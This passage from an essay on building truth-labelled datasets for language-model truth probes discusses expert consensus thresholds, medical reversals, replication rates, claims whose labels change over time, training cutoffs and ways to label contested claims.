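The record also depends on how Vickers applies the diversity condition. Nineteenth-century physicists agreed on much that their successors rejected, but Vickers replies that they never met the condition, because at least 99% of them were men, mostly wealthy and from a few Western countries. Vickers can make the condition this strict because the test is only meant to be sufficient. But anyone who can tighten a condition after seeing a failure will end up with a clean record, so the reply weakens the historical evidence for the test.

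The case of continental drift supports the condition better. From the 1930s to the 1950s, geologists in the United States, Britain and Australia tended to dismiss the theory, while those in South Africa were more open to it. An international survey would have shown this disagreement.

Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024) have since tried to run surveys of this kind in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion and extent of agreement*. They emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries and asked how far they agreed that science has shown beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Of the 6,807 who replied, 93.2% agreed. The figure had been 95.2% halfway through the survey, so the claim was above the threshold then but below it at the end.

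Few of the dissenters are likely to have had a rival theory of COVID-19. One explained that a virus triggers the disease but lifestyle and other illnesses help cause it. Others may believe that science never puts anything beyond reasonable doubt. At CONICET, Argentina's national research council, only 78% agreed with the original statement. When the survey team later asked scientists there whether "scientific evidence shows us" that a virus causes the disease, 142 of 143 agreed.

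Even the percentage depends on choices such as whether to count neutral answers. Vickers and colleagues therefore suggest comparing claims by the same method instead of using a fixed 95% threshold. On their method, a claim as secure as the viral cause of COVID-19 should score about 93%.

Medical panels often declare "consensus" at levels of agreement too low to justify a "true" label. *Expert consensus on endoscopic papillectomy using a Delphi process* sets the threshold at 70%. The *Italian Society of Anesthesia, Analgesia, Resuscitation, and Intensive Care expert consensus statement* on lung ultrasound requires 75%, or 14 of 18 experts. These thresholds may suit advice to doctors who have to act now, but a dataset that takes labels from consensus statements should record how each panel defined consensus.

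### How often researchers reverse accepted findings

The history of science has memorable examples of accepted claims that failed, but no figure for how often they fail. Medicine has better figures, because researchers regularly test treatments that doctors already use. In *A decade of reversal*, Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) reviewed the 2,044 original articles that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 363 tested an established practice. In 146 of the 363 (40.2%), the practice turned out to be no better than a lesser treatment, which they call a reversal. Another 138 (38.0%) reaffirmed the practice, and 79 were inconclusive.

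Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) extended the search to three journals in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*. They dropped 19 candidate reversals that systematic reviews contradicted, leaving 396. One concerned thigh-length compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended for preventing blood clots after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10% of those with stockings and 10.5% of those without developed clots. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* reviews cancer journals from 2009 to 2018.

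The rate depends heavily on the denominator:

| Review | Reversals | Share of all trials or articles on medical practices | Share of those that tested an established practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | 146 | 11% of 1,344 | 40% of 363 |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 396 | 13% of 3,017 | 24% of 1,644 |
| Cancer journals | 64 | 4% of 1,542 | 13% of 495 |

Researchers seldom run a trial of a practice that nobody doubts, so the practices they test are more likely than average to fail. These percentages therefore don't measure the share of all medical practices that fail.

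Single findings in the social sciences also often fail to replicate. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) repeated studies behind 274 claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. The new studies were large enough that half had at least a 99.6% chance of detecting the original effect if it was real and as large as reported. They found a statistically significant result in the original direction for 151 claims, or 55.1%. The rate was 49.3% when counted by paper, and it ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen ways of judging success.

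A failed replication does not show that the original claim is false. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the same data and found that one original study and one replication are often not enough to settle whether a claim is true. Combining the two, with corrections for bias in the original, ruled out "no effect" in 59.2% to 81.3% of the pairs, depending on the method. In the rest, even the existence of an effect remains in doubt. A labeller will make many mistakes by marking such claims true, and will make others by marking every failed replication false.

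### Why these rates do not apply to water

Tyner and colleagues sampled recent positive results, many of which had probably never had an independent check, so these figures don't imply that "Water contains hydrogen" has a 40% chance of being reversed. Chemists have checked the composition of water for more than two centuries by very different means, such as splitting it with an electric current to collect the hydrogen and burning hydrogen to get water back.

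Passing repeated checks can make a claim much more likely to be true. Suppose half the claims in a field are true, a true claim passes a check 90% of the time, and a false one passes 20% of the time. Each independent check a claim passes multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. After one check the odds are 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%. After five they are 4.5⁵ to 1, or about 1,845 to 1, a probability of 99.95%. If all five checks use the same faulty instrument, though, they provide little more evidence than one check.

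The claim that water contains hydrogen is also hard to overturn because chemists now use "water" to mean a substance whose molecules consist of hydrogen and oxygen, so a liquid without hydrogen would not count as water. A claim about whether stockings prevent clots doesn't have this support from a definition, because its truth depends on the size of an effect that varies between patients and is hard to measure.

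The share of consensus labels that are wrong, which the previous section called d, therefore varies with the kind of claim and how people established it.

### Six routes to a label

The table ranks six ways to justify a "true" label, from the safest to the weakest.

| Route | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Definition or proof | There is no largest prime number | The proof contains a mistake |
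| Direct lookup | Osaka is in Japan | The record is wrong, out of date or disputed |
| Repeated measurement | Africa and South America are moving apart | All the measurements share a flaw |
| Expert consensus | Smoking causes cancer | The experts share an assumption or follow one another |
| Single study | Activity trackers hinder long-term weight loss | Chance, bias or an unusual group of participants |
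| Working assumption | Some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve | Nobody has shown that it is true |

The table's order is only a rough guide. A lookup is only as good as its source, and Sevastopol shows that even a list of places can favour one side of a dispute. Consensus overlaps with the other routes, since experts usually agree because of proofs, measurements or many separate studies. A labeller needs consensus mainly for claims whose evidence is too varied or technical to assess directly. A claim can also move up the table as instruments improve. Vickers points out that nobody needs to poll geologists any more about whether continents drift, because satellites can measure the movement.

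Working assumptions come last, even though the people who use them may be confident in them. Computer scientists had an example in October 2026. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that any algorithm for this problem needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. Nobody had proved it, but decades of work had produced no algorithm that broke the limit, and many researchers assumed it to show that other problems were hard too.

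On 26 October, OpenAI released a proof, found by its AI and checked by the program Lean, that 3-SAT does not need exponential time. In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) described how researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Any dataset that had labelled "3-SAT needs exponential time" as true now contained a wrong label.

Suppose researchers had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that some other problem needs exponential time. Refuting the hypothesis would remove the support for that claim, but wouldn't necessarily make it false. The statement "If the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, this problem needs exponential time" could keep its "true" label because its proof would still be valid. The theorem would just be less useful.

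The hypothesis never met Vickers's criterion, because the researchers who relied on it called it a hypothesis and not an established fact. If a survey had asked them only whether they believed the hypothesis, their answers might not have shown this. A survey for a truth dataset should therefore ask respondents whether a claim is established, not just whether they expect it to be true.

### Written standards and graded evidence

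A dataset also needs a written rule for what counts as true. In TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans count a claim as true if it describes the literal truth about the real world. Claims that hold only within a belief system or tradition, such as astrology, count as false. For factual claims, they aim for roughly the standard that people apply to scientific articles or Wikipedia, and they give sources for their reference answers. An answer like "I don't know" counts as truthful because it contains no false claim.

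This standard works well for horoscopes and folklore but is less helpful for a claim supported by one good trial, because scientific articles report findings at every level of certainty. Two systems for grading evidence partly help with such claims.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) asks its report authors to rate both the evidence for a finding and the agreement among experts, and to combine these into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Where they can estimate a probability, they use fixed phrases, such as "very likely" for at least 90% and "virtually certain" for at least 99%. They can also state a finding as fact, with no rating. Vickers reports that IPCC authors do this by shared intuition, and that one of them asked where "very high confidence" ends and "established fact" begins. This is the boundary a labeller needs most, but nobody has defined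 it for IPCC authors.

GRADE, a system many medical guideline panels use, rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as bias, inconsistent results or imprecise estimates, and can raise it for a very large effect, for example. They are rating how sure they are about the size of an effect, so they can give "high certainty" to the finding that a treatment does nothing.

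A more elaborate scale can be less useful. *How can scientists bring research to use* describes a project on environment and health that first had experts rate knowledge on nine properties, each from 1 to 5. The method was hard to apply and the results were nearly impossible to summarise, so the project replaced it with a single five-point confidence scale modelled on the IPCC's, with a probability attached to each point.

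A truth dataset could similarly store a grade with each label. Researchers could then train a probe on only the top-graded labels, retrain it with the next grade included, and see whether the truth direction changes.

### Grading eight claims

In the example below, a claim gets the label "true" if it rests on proof, lookup, repeated measurement or expert consensus, no serious dispute remains about the claim as worded, and the wording leaves room for the revisions that experts think possible. The gradings are informal judgements, since nobody has surveyed experts on most of these claims.

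| Claim | Route | Agreement | Wording | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mathematics:* There is no largest prime number | Proof | Complete | Exact, and the proof covers it | Admit |
| *Chemistry:* The atomic number of gold is 79 | Lookup, backed by definition | Complete | Exact | Admit |
| *Geology:* Africa and South America are moving apart | Repeated measurement | No serious dispute | Gives no speed or cause | Admit |
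| *Medicine:* Smoking causes cancer | Consensus based on many studies | No serious dispute | Gives no mechanism or risk | Admit |
| *Cosmology:* The universe is 13.787 billion years old | Repeated measurement, read through one model | Strong on the rough age, weaker on the decimals | Too precise | Reword |
| *Palaeontology:* An asteroid impact alone wiped out the dinosaurs | Partial consensus | Experts dispute the role of volcanoes | "Alone" goes too far, and birds survived | Reword |
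| *Medicine:* Activity trackers hinder long-term weight loss | Single study | Unknown | Too general for one trial | Leave out |
| *Computer science:* P is not equal to NP | Working assumption | Widely believed, but unproved | Exact | Leave out |

The claim that P is not equal to NP means that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. It is as exact as the claim about primes, and most specialists believe it, but no one has proved it. It may well be true, but it shouldn't be labelled true until someone proves it.

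Wording a claim less precisely can make it safer to label true. The universe's age is estimated at 13.787 billion years, with an error of about 0.02 billion, so new data will probably change the last digits and make the exact statement false. "The universe is about 13.8 billion years old" would still be true after such a small change. It might not be after a larger one, since astronomers disagree about how fast the universe is expanding, and a faster expansion would make it younger in the standard model. "The universe is more than 10 billion years old" is safer still. Vickers recommends this kind of wording, which leaves out whatever future research could plausibly change.

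The disputed part of the asteroid claim can be removed in the same way. "A large asteroid struck the Earth about 66 million years ago" omits the impact's effect on the dinosaurs, so the dataset can include it.

The claim about activity trackers is harder to fix by rewording. It comes from a trial that Herrera-Perez and colleagues include among their reversals. People in a weight-loss programme lost 3.5 kg over two years with a tracker and 5.9 kg without one. "In a 2016 trial, the group with trackers lost less weight" is true and easy to look up, so it is safe to label. But it is now a claim about a publication, and a model could have learned a lot about trackers from training data that didn't cover that trial.

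If rewording adds "about" or "more than" only to the true statements, a probe may learn to detect cautious wording instead of truth. The false statements therefore need the same phrasing, and they also need to be wrong by a wide margin. "The universe is about 4 billion years old" is a good false partner for the true statement, but 13.5 billion would be a poor choice because a modest revision could make it the better estimate.

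### The cost of a strict rule

Strict rules favour often-repeated textbook facts, on which the five targets from the previous section mostly agree. A dataset with nearly perfect labels may therefore not show which target a probe reads. A looser rule would include more claims on which the targets differ, but some of the apparent differences would be labelling errors.

Part of this problem is avoidable, because a settled claim doesn't have to be a familiar one. Experts confidently reject many claims that many people believe. Arithmetic supplies claims that are certain but that almost nobody has ever written down, such as "4,817 times 392 is 1,888,264". If a probe gets one of these wrong, however, the model may have failed to do the multiplication. Marks and Tegmark chose simple claims to avoid this problem.

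Misconceptions and arithmetic still don't cover most of the claims people would want a truth probe to check. The rule excludes recent findings, disputed causes and unproved conjectures because their labels are unreliable, but people can't look up the truth of these claims for themselves.

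## Claims whose label changes with time

Even a claim that anyone can look up may need a different label later. "Tom Wolf is the governor of Pennsylvania" was true until January 2023, when Josh Shapiro took office. "Pluto is a planet" went from true to false in 2006 because astronomers adopted a new definition of "planet". Doctors once taught that stress was the main cause of stomach ulcers, but later found that a bacterium usually causes them. The right way to correct the label depends on whether the world, a definition or the evidence changed.

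### The world, the definition or the evidence

If the world changed, the old label was right for its time and the sentence needs a date. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) describes such facts with a function f(a, s, r), which gives the correct answer for a subject s and a relation r once someone supplies an anchor a, such as a year. If s is Pennsylvania and r is "governor", then

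f(2020, s, r) = Tom Wolf

f(2024, s, r) = Josh Shapiro

"Tom Wolf is the governor of Pennsylvania" leaves out the year, so its label depends on when someone checks it. Adding the year, as in "Tom Wolf was the governor of Pennsylvania in 2020", fixes the label, but a year isn't precise enough if the office changed hands during it. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) took its labels from Wikidata, a public database that records when people took and left office, and kept only years in which one person held the post throughout. That rule excludes 2023 for Pennsylvania, because Wolf and his successor were each governor for part of that year.

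When a definition changes, a claim's label can be ambiguous even if the claim includes a date. In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, be massive enough to be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition. Pluto itself had not changed, so "Pluto was a planet in 2000" is true by the usage of 2000 and false by the 2006 definition. Dataset builders have to state which convention they use, either in the sentence ("Under the 2006 definition, Pluto is a planet") or in the labelling rules. They also have to do this for the Sevastopol example from Marks and Tegmark's city statements, because its label depends on whose recognition of a border counts.

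When new evidence changes a claim's label, the old label was always wrong. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes ulcers. Anti-inflammatory painkillers cause many of the rest. "In 1970, stress was the main cause of ulcers" is therefore as false as the same claim without a date. "In 1970, most doctors blamed stress for ulcers" is true, but it is a claim about doctors. The only fix is to check the original claim against current sources and correct its label.

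| What changed | Example | Was the old label right at the time? | What the dataset needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The world* | Tom Wolf is the governor of Pennsylvania | Yes | A date in the sentence |
| *A definition* | Pluto is a planet | Yes, under the old convention | A stated convention |
| *The evidence* | Stress is the main cause of stomach ulcers | No | A re-check against current sources |

New evidence seldom turns a "true" label into a "false" one as cleanly as it did for ulcers. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collects medical reviews that the Cochrane Collaboration published between 2000 and 2024 and sorts their conclusions into "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". Reviewers had examined 1,535 questions more than once, and the verdict changed for 512 of them (33%). Of those 512, 237 began as "not enough information", the most common original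 verdict. In 2011, for example, reviewers could not tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. In 2019 they concluded that the drugs may help, though perhaps only a little. A dataset of settled claims should have excluded this question in 2011, and the word "may" is still a reason to exclude it. Cochrane often updates a review when new evidence appears, so the 33% is not a rate for medical claims in general.

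Other revisions change part of a claim. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, sorted 1,709 revisions of clinical guidelines into twelve kinds. The largest group, 541, were new recommendations, and others changed a dose, a threshold or the patients who qualify for a treatment. After a partial change, the old sentence may be too broad rather than plainly false, so both its wording and its label need rechecking.

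Guidelines can also change for reasons other than new evidence. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Korean obesity guidelines, which changed as new drugs became available. A claim such as "Drug X is the recommended treatment" therefore needs a date and the name of the guideline, and the dataset's maintainers should record why each label changed.

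### Testing a truth probe on old beliefs

Superseded claims are useful for testing a probe because past and present experts label them differently. Benjamin Sturgeon, David Demitri Africa and Sid Black used them in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* to study whether playing a historical character changes what a model represents as true. Their 15 personas were ten real people, including Charles Darwin, Ada Lovelace and Thucydides, and five types, such as a Renaissance adviser and a 1930s radio engineer.

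For each persona, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements in each category and Claude Opus 4.7 checked them. Half were about the persona's own field and half about general knowledge of the period. For Darwin, Opus 4.6 was told to use beliefs that were mainstream around 1882 but are false by modern consensus, and to exclude "Things that are debatable even today". It also had to write plain statements of under 30 words, without hedges like "approximately" or framing like "people believed that".

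Four of the categories cover every combination of past and present opinion. The aether and germ examples in the table come from the paper, and the other two are illustrations. The scores are for Llama 3.3 70B without any persona.

| Category | Experts today | The persona's era | Example | Average truth-probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Era-true | true | accepted | The Earth orbits the Sun (Darwin, 1882) | +0.41 |
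| Era-believed | false | accepted | The luminiferous aether transmits light waves (Darwin, 1882) | −1.10 |
| Era-false | false | rejected | The Sun orbits the Earth (Darwin, 1882) | −0.97 |
| Era-disbelieved | true | rejected | Germs cause disease (a persona from before the 1850s) | 0.24 below era-true, in a separate comparison |

The probe was a logistic regression trained on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets. It scored claims believed in a past era slightly lower than claims that people in the same era already rejected. If it had followed past consensus, it would have scored the believed claims about as high as true claims from that era.

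Sturgeon and colleagues then trained a second probe to distinguish era-believed from era-false claims, and it was correct 95.2% of the time. The model's activations therefore differ between the two categories, even though the truth probe gives them similar scores. They also calculated the cosine of the angle between the two probes' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was −0.003, closer to zero than the value of about 0.023 they would expect for two random directions.

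Training the model on in-character answers moved the probe's scores for claims believed in the character's era only 5% of the way from its average for false statements to its average for true ones. A more intensive kind of character training moved them 12% of the way.

### What the scores rule out

The low scores for era-believed claims are good evidence that this probe tracks present rather than past consensus. They can't show whether it tracks present consensus or truth, because Claude's instructions defined "false" as contradicted by modern consensus. A physicist in 1880 could have run the same experiment with beliefs from 1680. A probe that tracked the consensus of 1880 would have passed the test by giving the old errors low scores, but it would also have given a high score to the claim that the aether exists.

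The evidence from the era-disbelieved claims is much weaker. A probe that followed past consensus should score these truths well below era-true ones, but the gap of 0.24 could be chance (p = 0.15, with a gap in the expected direction for nine of the 15 personas). However, the topics in the two categories were not matched, and the comparison used layer 30. The probe was trained on plain text but applied to statements in chat format, and Sturgeon and colleagues report that between layers 24 and 30 it did no better than chance on ordinary true and false statements in that format. A probe that can't tell true from false would also show no gap between two sets of truths. Sturgeon and colleagues do not state which layer they used for the other three averages. If it was also layer 30, the probe clearly detected some difference between era-true and era-believed claims, but that difference is less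 certain to be truth.

Having a language model write and check the statements is a smaller problem for the main result, because with 1,800 statements per category, a few wrong labels would hardly change the averages. It matters more for the 95.2% probe. The model was told to include some invented historical events among the era-false claims, but to use superseded theories and common misconceptions for the era-believed claims. The probe may have learned to distinguish invented events from old theories, rather than claims people once rejected from claims they accepted.

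Sturgeon and colleagues also point out that era-believed claims are falsehoods that sound plausible, so the truth probe may be responding to some property other than truth. If that property were plausibility, era-believed claims should have scored higher than era-false ones, and they didn't. On a second model, Qwen 3 8B, the two kinds of claim scored about the same. But two models from one stage of training are a small sample, and other models might behave differently. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. As training went on, the models switched back and forth between following what is true and what sounds true.

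Most of these old beliefs are also famous mistakes. Modern writers who mention the aether almost always add that it does not exist, and Llama 3.3 was trained on a lot of modern writing. A claim that experts abandoned recently, or without much publicity, would be a harder test.

### Revisions near or after the training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. Elbadry and colleagues use September 2022 as the cutoff for Llama 2, four months before Josh Shapiro replaced Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania. When they asked Llama-2-7B-Chat who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, it named Wolf. The correct label for "Tom Wolf is the governor of Pennsylvania" is now "false", but the model's training text supports "true". A truth probe trained on many such labels would learn from activations that don't match them. The errors would also be systematic, since they would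 all concern offices whose holders changed recently.

Elbadry and colleagues therefore made one set of labels depend on the model. A fact has "drifted" for a model if the answer at the model's training cutoff differs from the answer in April 2026. The governorship has drifted for Llama 2 but not for a model whose training text ends in 2024. They trained linear probes on six models to predict drift, using 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and owners. The models had up to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024.

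The drift probes reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.93 on questions about years after the cutoff. Including earlier years raised the scores to between 0.94 and 0.98, but partly because the year in the question revealed the answer. Probes designed to detect truth did little better than guessing, with averages of 0.55 for Azaria and Mitchell's method and 0.53 for contrast-consistent search. The drift direction was also nearly perpendicular to that of a probe for correct answers, with cosines of at most 0.09. So a truth probe can't be used to find the labels that have gone out of date.

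A model's training data cannot cover events that happened after its cutoff, so the drift probe is presumably predicting which posts were likely to change hands. A simple formula based on how often each post changed hands in the past reached 0.71, compared with 0.91 for the probe on the same questions, so the probe uses more than the rate of turnover. Drift scores could help someone maintaining a dataset decide what to re-check. In a simulation, Elbadry and colleagues looked up the 20% of answers with the highest drift scores and found 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 49% when they used the formula.

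Even when training text includes a revision to a claim, most of the text may predate the revision. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, counted phrases of the form "In 2015" in the training text of OLMo 2, an open model whose data run to December 2023. The most frequent year was 2008 in the main stage of training and 2010 in the second.

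Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, studied how old and new answers compete within a model, using 8,746 changes of office holder from Wikidata. They asked four models, with up to 8 billion parameters, who holds each post. The models gave the older name a higher probability in 53% to 54% of cases. Often the model didn't know the newer name. In 4% to 10% of the cases where it could produce the newer name, it had both answers and preferred the old one. Adding a date, as in "As of 2022, who was...", brought out the newer answer in 61% to 81% of these conflicts. A probe trained to detect the conflicts did much worse than the drift probes, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.66.

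Putting the date in the sentence itself seems to matter. Van Adrichem and colleagues told models at the start of a conversation that it was some other year. When asked what year it was, the models gave the new year 94.6% of the time. They also measured an implied year from the verb a model predicts after "In 2019 there", where "was" implies that 2019 is past and "will" implies that it is still to come. The instruction moved the implied year to the new one only 1.7% of the time. So a researcher who announces that it is 2020 and then presents "Tom Wolf is the governor of Pennsylvania" can't assume that the model will treat "is" as referring to 2020.

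A model may also use different components to process dated sentences than timeless ones. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) identifies attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another, that help models recall facts tied to a year. Strengthening these heads' activity changed the models' answers to dated questions. A truth probe trained only on sentences like "Paris is in France" should therefore be tested on dated facts before it is used to judge them.

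### How recent medical knowledge fades

In medicine, the training cutoff is a less sharp boundary than these examples suggest. Guan and colleagues wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about points on which a newer guideline differs from an older one. Accuracy fell gradually for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. They suggest this is because newer guidelines appear less often in the training text. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the outdated one 15%, and two other wrong options a combined 3%, so most of its wrong answers had once been correct.

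Vladika and colleagues found a similar imbalance in OLMo's training text, where older Cochrane reviews are mentioned more often than newer ones. On the 512 questions whose verdict had changed, eight models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. They interpret this as reliance on outdated knowledge. But a model guessing evenly among the three possible verdicts would choose the outdated one 33% of the time, so these figures are weak evidence that the models prefer old verdicts.

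Adding a date to a medical claim makes its label stable but can make the claim harder for a model to judge. When Guan and colleagues asked models what an older guideline had recommended, and named its year, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current recommendations. A truth probe could fail on such a claim because the model never learned it well.

A dataset can account for these changes by storing three dates with each claim: the date the claim refers to, if any; the date someone last checked the label; and the date the accepted answer last changed. Researchers training a probe can then leave out claims whose answer changed after the model's training cutoff or shortly before it. Because the model's accuracy declines gradually toward the cutoff, a margin of several years is safer than a few months, though no study gives an exact figure.

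### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers have trained language models entirely on old text, and these models could help distinguish truth from present consensus. If a model's training text ends in 1930, it reflects the consensus of that time, in which today's experts know of many mistakes.

Instructing a modern model to behave as if it had an earlier cutoff is not a good substitute for training a model on older text, because the instruction doesn't reliably remove later knowledge (Varnum et al., 2026, *Time Machine Experiments*). *Introducing talkie* describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931 and a "modern twin" with the same design trained on recent web pages. The pre-1931 model does worse on knowledge tests, but removing questions that make no sense from the standpoint of 1930 roughly halves the gap.

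It is hard to keep later writing out of a collection of old text. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model on classical Chinese books supposed to date from before 1840. Liu's first attempt dated some books by the first dynasty named in their opening lines, which assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. A more careful selection still included at least four later books and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

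Liu measured the cutoff by surprisal, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. Relative to a modern model's, the corrected model's surprisal was about 1.38 times as high for accounts of events after 1840 as for accounts of events up to 1820. For other modern models, the same ratio was between 0.99 and 1.01. The increase began before 1840 and was gradual, partly because the court chronicles in the training text end in 1820. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar pattern in English models trained on old text. Their surprisal is higher for events after their cutoffs, while Llama-3.1-8B's changes little over time.

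Surprisal measures how familiar a text is, not whether the model represents it as true, and it also varies with style. *Chronologic (2026)* tested how well models recognise authentic period answers by scoring the likelihood of each possible answer. Modern models sometimes did worse than random guessing because they assigned higher likelihoods to answers in modern prose than to genuine period answers.

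No published study seems to have trained a truth probe on one of these models. Researchers could do so with talkie and its modern twin by training a probe in each on statements about cities, using only cities and borders that were the same in 1930, and then applying both probes to "The continents move". Text from before 1931 contains arguments for this claim, but most geologists still rejected it. A low score in talkie and a high one in the twin would suggest that the probes follow the consensus of the training text. High scores in both would be evidence that the probes follow truth rather than consensus, if the result held for many such claims and no later text had leaked into talkie's training data. The cause of stomach ulcers would be a poor choice of topic, because text from before 1931 contains no evidence about the bacterium involved.

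## Contested, indeterminate and unknown claims

Adding a date to a claim or rechecking its label helps only if someone knows the answer. For many claims nobody does, because experts disagree, nobody has been able to check, or the claim has no single answer. A truth probe with only two classes will still score such a claim as true or false.

### Six kinds of neither claim

Some researchers give these claims a third label, "neither". At least six kinds of claim could end up with it.

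| Claim | Truth in the world | What people know | What a model has read |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Contested:* Volcanic eruptions helped kill off the dinosaurs | True or false | Experts have evidence and disagree about what it means | A lot, on both sides |
| *Not yet investigated:* There is life under the ice of Europa | True or false | Nobody has been able to check | Mostly speculation |
| *Vague:* Denver is a big city | Depends on where "big" begins | The population, which doesn't settle the matter | A lot |
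| *Normative:* Euthanasia should be legal | Philosophers disagree about whether such claims can be true | The facts, which don't settle the matter | A lot, on both sides |
| *Fictional:* Gotham City is in New Jersey | Not true, since there is no such city | What the comics say | A lot, as fiction |
| *Unknown to the model:* A bakery that opened in Ghent last week closes on Mondays | True or false | The baker knows | Nothing |

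A single "neither" label doesn't record what it would take to settle each claim. A phone call would settle the claim about the bakery, and a spacecraft might settle the one about Europa, but no measurement will settle whether euthanasia should be legal. A claim can also belong to several kinds at once. For example, "Moderate drinking is bad for you" is contested, and it is also vague because of the word "moderate".

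Rewording removes some of these problems. "Denver has more than 500,000 inhabitants" isn't vague, and adding "In the Batman comics" to the claim about Gotham City lets people look it up. Without that addition, even the label "neither" is disputable, because Bertrand Russell held that a simple statement about something that doesn't exist is false, while P. F. Strawson replied that it is neither true nor false.

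The single label also affects what a probe learns. A probe trained on "neither" examples will pick up whatever they have in common, and the six kinds may have little in common inside a model. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, compared statements about fictional places with statements about places with computer-generated names. They measured the average probability a model gives to the names as it reads. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was 0.248 in true statements about cities, 0.182 in statements about fictional places and 0.021 in statements with computer-generated names.

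The activations differed as well. In the first version of the study, which covered 16 models, the average distance between the activations of true and fictional city statements was 2.28. The distance between true statements and those with made-up names was only 0.58, not much more than the 0.40 between true and false statements.

Normative claims may also differ from other neither claims. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) found that chat models answer more consistently on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, than on controversial ones, such as euthanasia. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent across questions on the same topic when the topic was uncontroversial, while for GPT-4o the difference was about 17%. These results concern the models' answers, not their activations, but they are another reason not to assume that a probe will respond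 to all neither claims in the same way.

### Four ways to label a disputed claim

Suppose a survey asks 100 geologists whether volcanic eruptions helped kill off the dinosaurs, and 70 agree, 20 disagree and 10 are undecided. A dataset builder who labels the claim by majority vote gives it the same label as "Paris is in France", and training then pushes the probe to score both claims as high as possible. Four other policies treat such claims more carefully.

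| Policy | Label | Output the probe is trained to give |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the claim | None | None, so the score depends entirely on other claims |
| Add a third class | Neither | 0% true, 0% false, 100% neither |
| Use a number from 0 to 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Keep the whole spread | 70 agree, 20 disagree, 10 undecided | 70% agree, 20% disagree, 10% undecided |

**Excluding the claim** is the usual choice. Azaria and Mitchell, for example, dropped the facts that their checkers questioned. This avoids doubtful labels, but the probe will still produce a score if someone later applies it to the volcano claim. Nothing in the training data determines whether that score should be high, low or close to the boundary.

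Adding a third class, "neither", means the probe doesn't have to classify every claim as true or false. However, the volcano claim would get the same label if only 20 geologists agreed and 70 disagreed, so the label doesn't show which way expert opinion leans. The builder also has to choose a cut-off. If "true" requires 95% agreement, a claim with 94% agreement gets the same "neither" label as one that splits experts evenly.

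**A number** keeps the direction. For a label of 0.7, logistic regression uses the loss

loss(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

where p is the probe's output after σ has squeezed it between 0 and 1. The loss is lowest at p = 0.7, where it is 0.61. An output of 0.99 would more than double it, to 1.39. Training therefore pushes the probe towards a score of about 0.85, since σ(0.85) is 0.7.

The label of 0.7 counts the undecided geologists as if they disagreed. Leaving them out gives 70/90, or 0.78. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) uses a formula of this kind for opinion statements:

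n(r > 4) / (n(r > 4) + n(r < 4))

where n counts the people whose rating r is above or below 4. Anyone who chose 4 drops out. If 7 people agree, 3 disagree and 90 are neutral, the result is 0.7, exactly as if 70 had agreed and 30 had disagreed.

Labelling a claim with **the whole spread** of expert answers keeps information that a single number can lose. If experts are evenly split, the label is 50% agree, 50% disagree and 0% undecided. If they are all undecided, it is 100% undecided. A single number could be 0.5 in both cases. To use the spread, the probe needs a separate output for each answer. If the survey offers only "agree" and "disagree", the spread adds nothing in training, because 70 copies of a claim labelled true and 30 labelled false lead to the same probe as 100 copies labelled 0.7.

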